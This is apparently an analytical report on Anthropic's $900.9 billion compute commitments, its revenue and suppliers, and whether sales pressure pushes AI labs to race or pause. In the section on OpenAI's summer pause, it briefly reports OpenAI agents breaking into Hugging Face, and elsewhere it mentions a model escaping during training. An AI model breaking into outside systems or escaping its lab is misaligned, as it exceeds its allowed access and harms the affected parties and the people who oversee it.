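Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments came to $900.9 billion in its amended filing of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Press estimates two weeks earlier ranged from $542 billion to about $800 billion. The first filing left the overall total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and treated leases and future chip purchases differently.

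The table gives the terms for four suppliers, from Sean and from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
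| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The SpaceX contracts are much looser, and SpaceX can also cancel them.

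Much of the rest is leases. Under a new programme, Anthropic Direct, partners provide the buildings and power while Anthropic takes on the cost of the equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's rent under five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. This is a big change for a company that spent $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of the year.

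Tully calculates that 70% of $630 billion in contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. That figure comes from the first filing, and the proportion may differ for the $900.9 billion.

Even the larger total leaves out Anthropic's agreement to buy further capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. That capacity would cost an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, and including it would take the total past $1 trillion. Anthropic omits it from its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery and pricing.

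The payments are spread unevenly. The table below assumes that the $451.6 billion Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030 includes the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

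Payments are therefore heaviest between late 2027 and 2030. The lower average after 2030 includes only the contracts signed so far, and a lab still growing then will have signed many more.

### Customers have promised far less

The $13.8 billion that customers had contracted to spend is only about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay in the year after September, and some of that customer spending may come in later years. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year, non-cancellable contracts with minimum spending. This seems to be working, since contracted revenue rose by $3 billion, or 28%, between June and September. But the discounts lower the revenue from each token, so Anthropic gives up some margin to make its revenue more certain.

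Fixed computing costs make profits very sensitive to prices. If Anthropic had sold the same tokens for 10% less in the third quarter, its revenue would have fallen by $1.7 billion. It would have saved a little on resale fees and nothing on computing, so its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $2.1 billion. The same effect helped Anthropic in the second quarter, when its sales grew much faster than its computing costs.

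### How much growth would cover the payments

A simple projection of the sales needed starts from third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an average of $5.65 billion a month. It assumes that September's revenue equalled that average and that revenue grows at a constant monthly rate from October.

Anthropic also has costs other than computing. Excluding the donation charge, they were about a third of third-quarter revenue, and the projection keeps them at a third of revenue. The projection also assumes that Anthropic makes the $70.7 billion of payments on schedule, cancels nothing, buys no other computing and borrows nothing from its suppliers.

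| Monthly growth | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Left after other costs | Surplus or shortfall after paying $70.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $67.8 billion | $45.2 billion | −$25.5 billion |
| 3% | $82.6 billion | $55.1 billion | −$15.6 billion |
| 10% | $133.0 billion | $88.6 billion | +$17.9 billion |

Anthropic would break even if its sales grew by nearly 7% a month. Sacra put its run rate at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, which implies growth of roughly 6% to 7% a month, so the company was close to the break-even pace in the autumn.

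The shortfall would be about $17 billion, rather than $25.5 billion, if revenue stayed flat at October's $80 billion run rate instead of the third-quarter average. The estimate may also overstate cash costs, because the expenses assumed to take up the other third of revenue include pay in shares, which uses no cash.

Anthropic could also reduce its payments by ending its contracts with SpaceX. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. If it gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended, it could avoid roughly $9 billion to $16 billion of payments by the end of September 2027, provided the $70.7 billion figure is based on the contracts continuing. It would then have less computing to sell, so ending the contracts would make sense if demand were weak but not if prices were falling.

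Over a longer period, modest growth matters more than the first year's shortfall. If revenue grew 3% a month until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $682 billion in total and have $455 billion left after other costs, just enough to cover the $451.6 billion of commitments. By then its annualized revenue would be over $300 billion, more than half the annual rate of world spending on cloud infrastructure in mid-2026. The 10% case is useful only for the first year, since growth at that rate through 2030 would take revenue to nearly $9 trillion a year.

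Anthropic can cover shortfalls from its savings for some time. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of those shares were sold by existing shareholders. Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each, which brought in $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

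These two sums come to about $211 billion, three times the first year's payments. If sales did not grow and payments after September 2027 were spread evenly, the money would cover Anthropic's shortfalls until about the spring of 2030. Flat sales would therefore be a serious problem but not an immediate one. The money would run out sooner if revenue fell or if Anthropic bought computing beyond its existing commitments.

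### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic, rent computing power to it, use and resell Claude, and sell rival models of their own. Forlini notes Anthropic's warning that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first.

Google's and Amazon's latest investments in Anthropic are tied to this relationship. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and offered to invest up to $20 billion more through 2030. Amazon bought about $5 billion under an April agreement and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones.

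Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic are too small to account for its commitments to buy computing from them. Google's $30 billion is a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic owes it, and Amazon's $20 billion is less than a fifth of the minimum owed to Amazon. Even if Anthropic spent every dollar with the company that invested it, customers and other investors would have to supply most of what the two clouds expect to receive. Critics often describe such deals as suppliers paying themselves, and the investments do make demand look stronger than it is.

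Google's offer is less useful as insurance than you might expect from its size. It depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the targets. Anthropic has met them so far, but if its sales collapsed, it could lose access to the money just when it needed it. The offer also shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public sale.

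Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that could not become shares because Amazon's stake would have exceeded an agreed limit of 12%. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If those agreements include Bedrock, Amazon could keep part of customers' payments for Claude as repayment. Anthropic would still record the sales as revenue but would receive less cash.

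Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9% a year, $100 of rent financed this way becomes a debt of $154 after five years. This defers payment for today's computing to the years when Anthropic's other payments are highest.

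### What an order backlog means

A cloud provider's order backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. AWS's backlog was about $578 billion at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals 19% of it. Investors often treat a growing backlog as proof that businesses want more AI.

Anthropic's share of the cloud providers' backlog mostly reflects the demand the lab expects from its customers. Those customers have promised Anthropic about five cents for every dollar it has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that signs a ten-year contract with AWS to run its accounts pays from its existing business, whereas Anthropic depends on sales it has yet to make or on investors' willingness to cover the difference.

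Sean regards the three minimums as some of the clouds' most dependable AI revenue because Anthropic must pay them even if it uses less computing. The contracts do require this, but Zinner points out that a right to payment doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Anthropic's savings make default unlikely for the next few years, so the doubt applies mainly to payments from about 2029 on.

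The providers must also deliver the capacity before they can count most of this backlog as revenue. Microsoft told investors in late October that some AI chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

S&P Global expected Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to spend $495 billion on capital projects in 2026, partly to fill such orders. That is seven times what Anthropic owes all its suppliers over the following year. The spending also serves the three companies' own products, other cloud customers and OpenAI, so Anthropic's finances alone aren't enough to judge whether the construction will pay off.

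The providers report that demand for computing exceeds what they can supply. Much of that demand comes from labs, so a shortage doesn't prove that businesses are buying enough AI to pay for the computing. The shortage does lower the risk to the providers, because if one lab gave up capacity, they could rent it to another customer. About half of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter went on short-term capacity at a premium. This is good evidence that the shortage is real, because a buyer has little reason to pay a premium when suppliers have capacity to spare.

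### Whether demand can support the commitments

Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, argues that demand for AI can't support what the labs have promised to spend. His case was strongest in 2025, when Anthropic's AWS bill exceeded its revenue. Anthropic's spending on computing fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of that year to 55% of revenue a year later. Still, the projection supports a narrower claim, that if sales stayed flat, Anthropic could not meet its existing commitments through 2030 without raising more money.

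Mowshowitz reads the same filing favourably. Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion, so building the business had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. He also called Anthropic profitable, which was reasonable for the second quarter but not for the third. The roughly $10 billion used so far is weak evidence about the future, because the next year's commitments are seven times as large.

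The two readings mostly concern different periods. Anthropic's cash makes the next two or three years look manageable, but the payments due by 2030 require growth that nobody can predict from seven quarters of results. Growth of 3% a month is slow for Anthropic, but few companies of its size have kept it up for four years. If token prices fall, Anthropic would also have to sell far more tokens to achieve it.

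According to EconoTimes' report on the $900.9 billion total, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans for this uncertainty by basing its computing purchases on a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. He said buying too little would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He made these remarks in December 2025, before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, so they don't show whether those contracts meet the same standard.

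## Whether growing sales push labs to accelerate

Amodei's reason for buying plenty of computing is that having too little would send customers to competitors. The same risk is a reason to train new models quickly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

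The commercial version of this argument has four premises:

1. Customers pay much more for the best models than for merely good ones.
2. A lead is short, because rivals match the best model and prices fall.
3. Sales, and investors' expectations of future sales, pay for the next model.
4. A lab owes its computing suppliers the same amount whether or not it pauses.

If all four hold, a lab that slows down alone loses revenue, and it loses more when customers' spending is growing quickly. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

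How much business a lab risks by pausing depends largely on what it pauses. If it stops training new models, it can still sell the ones it has, so it risks only the business it would lose to rivals with something better.

### What customers pay for the best model

Frontier models accounted for 69.5% of the AI spending in Ramp's token records in October 2026, so businesses pay for quality. But Ramp counts every model above a certain price as frontier, so this figure doesn't show whether customers pay extra for the best model.

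Weak demand for Claude Fable 5 suggests that most businesses won't pay extra for it. Fable costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.6, and its share of business spending on Anthropic was still stuck at 11% in late August, according to Fortune (2026).

Customers moved much faster to a new model in Anthropic's less expensive Opus line. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic in July, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0%, Fable for 8.0% and Opus 5 for 3.5%. Anthropic released Opus 5 only on July 24, so if spending was even through the month, the model accounted for about 14% of spending in its first eight days, more than Fable's average for July. Over a third of the spending in the breakdown isn't assigned to any listed model, so the comparison between models is more reliable than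 the percentages themselves.

The first premise is therefore too strong. Businesses want the best model they can get at roughly the price they already pay. A lab that falls behind wouldn't lose much of a price premium for the top model, but it could lose customers to a rival with a better ordinary model.

### Customers who moved after a release

The clearest case of customers moving between labs is from early 2026. Cledara, a software-payments company, tracks what its customers in Britain, Europe and the United States spend on each lab. *OpenAI vs Anthropic* (van Leeuwen, 2026) reports that in January the average customer spent $1,049 at Anthropic and $1,050 at OpenAI. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5. Its average rose to $1,351 that month and $1,548 in March, while OpenAI's rose to $1,172 and then fell to $1,014.

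Spending per Anthropic customer had already been growing by about 18% a month since October when Opus 4.6 was released. It grew 29% in February and 15% in March, or about 21% a month over the two months. The release may have added a little to the existing trend.

Politics also played a part. In late February, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted military use of Claude, and OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal that set off a boycott of ChatGPT. The drop in spending per OpenAI customer followed in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.4. The March figures are also provisional, because van Leeuwen published them on March 25.

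Many of Anthropic's customers had not bought AI from another provider first. *The Great AI Switching*, an independent dashboard built on Ramp's card data, tracks firms buying AI for the first time. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the share choosing OpenAI fell from 82% to 32%, while the share choosing Anthropic rose from 13% to 65%. Over the same period, the share of Anthropic's customers who had used another provider first fell from 78% to 34%. A lab that falls behind may therefore lose first-time buyers well before existing customers, and the damage to its revenue would build slowly.

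In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested what happens when a lab loses its best model. It used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, though Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, and that it restored Fable about two and a half weeks later. Anthropic's revenue still grew 144% that quarter, but Fable had been on sale for only a few days before the shutdown, so not many customers could have come to depend on it.

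### How long a lead lasts

Technical leads are short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4 and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on September 30. Sol matched Astra on a test of difficult software engineering at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Information. OpenAI ran this single test on its own models, but the result means Astra's advantage over cheaper models in that kind of work lasted 26 days.

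PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months. At that rate, a leading lab that stopped improving its models for three months would keep between 71% and 84% of its lead. The note argues that sales are more durable than benchmark leads, because companies build Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software, and replacing it takes more than choosing another model.

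The two labs' revenue is a rough measure of a lead in sales. The table uses Anthropic's filed figures and estimates OpenAI's earlier revenue by working backwards from its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, using the growth rates 孙 gives.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 45% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
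| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

OpenAI counts only a fifth of its Azure sales as revenue, so the two companies' levels aren't comparable, but the changes are still informative. Anthropic gained 18 percentage points in one quarter and kept them the next, although reports at the time described OpenAI as recovering at Anthropic's expense. OpenAI did recover, but only in the sense that its growth rate caught up with Anthropic's. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter, while its consumer sales grew 20%.

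Ramp's count of paying customers shows a similar pattern. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, when 34.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's, according to VentureBeat (2026). Six months later, Anthropic still led, 44.8% to 40.6%.

A lead is less secure than customer counts suggest, because many firms buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6%, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both labs. These firms can move work from one lab to the other the same day without cancelling anything. In Ramp's token records, OpenAI's share of spending fell by about a fifth in four weeks that autumn.

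New competitors can also gain customers quickly. Kharazian found that the share of businesses on Ramp paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose 2.2 percentage points from September to October, reaching 6.3%. He expects a three-way race that pushes prices down further.

### Who pays for the next model

OpenAI still relies on investors. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion while its revenue was $10 billion, so customers covered a little under half of its costs. The Wall Street Journal judged that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Straits Times reported the first $11 billion of that round (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), which would cover about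 one more quarter of losses.

Anthropic's position is almost the reverse. Its sales from 2023 to September 2026 came to about $38 billion, and investors had put in $141 billion, most of which was still unspent. According to Nolan, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15% of revenue in the third quarter, excluding pay in shares and the donation charges. That is about $2.5 billion after the costs of research and serving customers. Revenue from customers now covers current development, which leaves investors' money available for the much larger computing bills to come.

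Investors care about growth because it is their main evidence of future sales. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% a quarter, prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by only about 4%, though traders already knew it had had a difficult summer. But 4% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking is $56 billion, more than three times its revenue for the quarter. A small change in expectations can therefore matter more to the owners than a large loss of current sales.

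Anthropic's shareholders have little power to order it to speed up. According to its registration statement, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but that puts less pressure on a company with years of cash than on OpenAI, which needs to raise money soon.

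### Computing that a lab must pay for anyway

Anthropic's computing bill wouldn't shrink with its sales, so most of the revenue it lost during a pause would come straight out of profit.

A pause in training would also free some computing. Published estimates imply that development took between 36% and 73% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half. The same share of its $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter would be between $3.6 billion and $7.2 billion. Anthropic paid $5.0 billion that quarter for expensive short-term capacity. A lab that stopped large training runs for three months could use some of its training chips to serve customers and let some short-term contracts end.

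Anthropic would save less than its full development budget, because safety research and testing would continue and some chips don't suit both kinds of work. But if half the development capacity replaced short-term capacity at the same cost, the company would save $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion. At least while computing is scarce, idle training time therefore costs less than the fourth premise implies, although fixed obligations do make losing customers expensive.

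### The cost of a three-month pause

A simple formula gives the sales that a lab would lose by pausing alone:

lost sales = weekly revenue × weeks of delay × share of revenue that leaves

Anthropic's revenue averaged $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. Losing a fifth of that for 13 weeks would cost the company about $3.4 billion (1.3 × 13 × 0.2).

That calculation holds revenue flat. The table adds growth and starts every case at $1.3 billion a week, so that only the growth rate differs. The autumn rate of 6.5% a month is the middle of the range that Anthropic's run rates imply for July to October. The spring rate of about 35% a month compounds to 144% in a quarter. The 20% column is based on OpenAI's bad month in Ramp's token records. The 5% column represents a case in which most customers stay, as they did when Fable disappeared.

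| Growth without a pause | Revenue over 13 weeks | Lost if 5% leaves | Lost if 20% leaves | Lost if nobody leaves but growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16.9 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.4 billion | $0 |
| Autumn 2026 | $18.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $26.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $9.5 billion |

When customers leave for rivals, the lab's loss depends more on the share of revenue that leaves than on how fast sales are growing. The loss is 43% higher at the spring growth rate than at the autumn rate, but it quadruples if the share leaving rises from 5% to 20%. Nobody knows that share well.

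The last column describes a lab whose growth comes entirely from new models, so its sales stay flat during a pause. For such a lab, a pause costs six times as much at the spring growth rate as at the autumn rate. Anthropic was probably somewhere between the two cases. Most of its revenue growth came from existing customers, many of whom were taking up Claude Code, and much of that growth would have continued for a few months without a better model. But it wouldn't have continued indefinitely, because Claude Code also became more useful as the models behind it improved.

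The figures are calculated as if customers left at once and returned when the pause ended. In practice they would leave gradually, which would lower the loss during the pause, and some would stay away afterwards. If a fifth of revenue were lost for another 13 weeks, the total loss over six months would be $8.2 billion at autumn growth and $18.1 billion at spring growth. Growth matters more over this longer period because the customers who stayed away would have been spending far more by the end.

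A pause became more expensive for Anthropic in dollars even after its growth slowed, because the boom had left it with more sales to lose. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned only about $0.36 billion a week. Even if revenue had then grown at the spring rate, losing a fifth of it for 13 weeks would have cost $1.5 billion, less than half the autumn figure of $3.7 billion.

Anthropic could afford any of these losses. The $8.2 billion is about 4% of the cash it had after its share sale. OpenAI could less easily afford a loss. Losing a fifth of its $0.77 billion a week for 13 weeks would cost it about $2 billion and increase its quarterly operating loss by roughly 18%, just as it was asking investors for more money.

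OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors.

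OpenAI's revenue still rose nearly 50% that quarter. Customers were buying models it had finished earlier, so a short pause needn't interrupt sales right away, but that quarter's revenue doesn't show what happens a few months later, when the delayed models are missing. The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more researchers would have left without it. He also expected market pressure to help determine how long such pauses last.

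### If spending grows more slowly

Slower growth in spending should reduce the pressure on labs, since there are fewer new sales to miss out on. It could also make them compete harder for the sales that remain. Suppose a lab's market share falls from 40% to 36% in a month. If the market grows 35% that month, the lab's sales still rise by 21%, but if it grows 1%, they fall by 9%. Managers and investors tolerate a loss of market share much more easily when sales are still rising.

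OpenAI's behaviour in the third quarter looks more like competition for market share. It cut prices, moved resources from projects such as its video app to its coding product, Codex, and released two major models within a month. But OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic earlier in the year and might have done all this even if the market had been growing faster. One quarter is too little evidence to tell whether slower market growth was the cause.

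Labs might also shift effort from improving capability to making models cheaper. Ramp argued in September that growing use of cheaper models and mediocre demand for Fable threatened labs that depend on frontier spending. If customers won't pay for the top model, a lab has less reason to hurry to build the next one. But the timing of Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that the two kinds of work aren't really alternatives. OpenAI built the expensive model first and matched it with a cheaper one within weeks, probably by using much of the same research. Lower computing costs per task also leave a lab with more to spend on training.

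### Do business customers reward caution?

Companies want reliable suppliers that don't embarrass them, so a careful lab might gain customers by slowing down. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he writes, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. Cledara's data fit this to some extent, since the share of firms paying OpenAI fell by roughly 15% between January and mid-March, which included the Pentagon dispute.

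Customers' interest in safety has limits. A bank will notice if a model gives wrong answers or leaks its data, but it suffers little of the harm if a model escapes from a lab during training. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and its business sales doubled that quarter. Ramp found that OpenAI's customer numbers were weak in July and August, so the break-in may have put off some buyers, but new models and lower prices outweighed any such effect. Safety measures can also reduce sales, as Anthropic's data-retention rules for Fable may have done.

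### Reasons to race other than sales

Labs were racing before they had much to sell. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, when it was already training models to compete with OpenAI's. Governments also have reasons to keep labs racing. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports the Trump administration's view, as expressed by the Treasury, that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

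Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly, because protecting infrastructure from other AI systems will require powerful AI. In the same passage, he writes that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

If these motives are strong enough, labs would keep accelerating even if business spending stopped growing. Sales would still affect their speed, because a lab that wants to beat China or cure diseases needs money for chips, and growing revenue provides it. It is therefore easier to show that sales help fund acceleration than that commercial pressure is the labs' main motive for it.

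### What the labs say about pace

Anthropic's filing contains a reason to move quickly as well as a warning against doing so. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

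Anthropic warns investors in the same document that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In the November amendment, according to Rijo, Anthropic now expects that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) adds that the company was slow to notice past accelerations. Anthropic also states that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight.

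Companies list many dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and claims of imminent breakthroughs can attract investors. But Amodei made the same points before the filing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly and that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one on its own, which was to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The other two require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

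Amodei's November essay announced further voluntary steps, so Mowshowitz's October reading may be slightly too harsh. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a lab that races to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to race, and that it could set the example from second place.

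OpenAI has made stronger promises about acting alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company will slow or stop any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Its August pause makes this promise more credible. However, The Rundown AI (2026) points out that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

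Google has said less. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei's September essay. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment signed "Pacing the Frontier". Google's position matters because it can pay for models out of its other businesses, and losing AI customers would hurt it less than either rival.

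### Changing the incentive

If all the leading labs slowed together, customers would have no better model to switch to. The share that leaves in the cost table would fall towards zero, and a lab would lose at most the growth that depended on its new models. At autumn rates, that is up to $1.6 billion over three months. In a boom like the one in spring, it could be $9.5 billion, so an agreement would be easier to reach while spending is growing slowly. Some of that money would still arrive later, once the new models came out.

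Both leading labs have asked for arrangements of this kind. In June, Anthropic called for labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Days later, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). By the autumn, Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, and Amodei was proposing a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement and a mechanism for pacing frontier development.

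Labs can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Labs also need a way to check that others are complying, since a lab that trained in secret during a pause would take customers from those that stopped. Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that check, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

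Trent sees these proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves, and calls the word "frontier" a moat. He has a point, because a joint slowdown would probably also slow the fall in prices and make it harder for customers to use one lab's offer to bargain with another. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the handful of labs building the most capable systems, which would leave smaller companies free to catch up. But that freedom weakens the agreement, because a long pause would give the makers of open-weight models time to match the labs that had stopped. A short pause would move few customers to open-weight models, which take only about 1% of business AI spending on Ramp.
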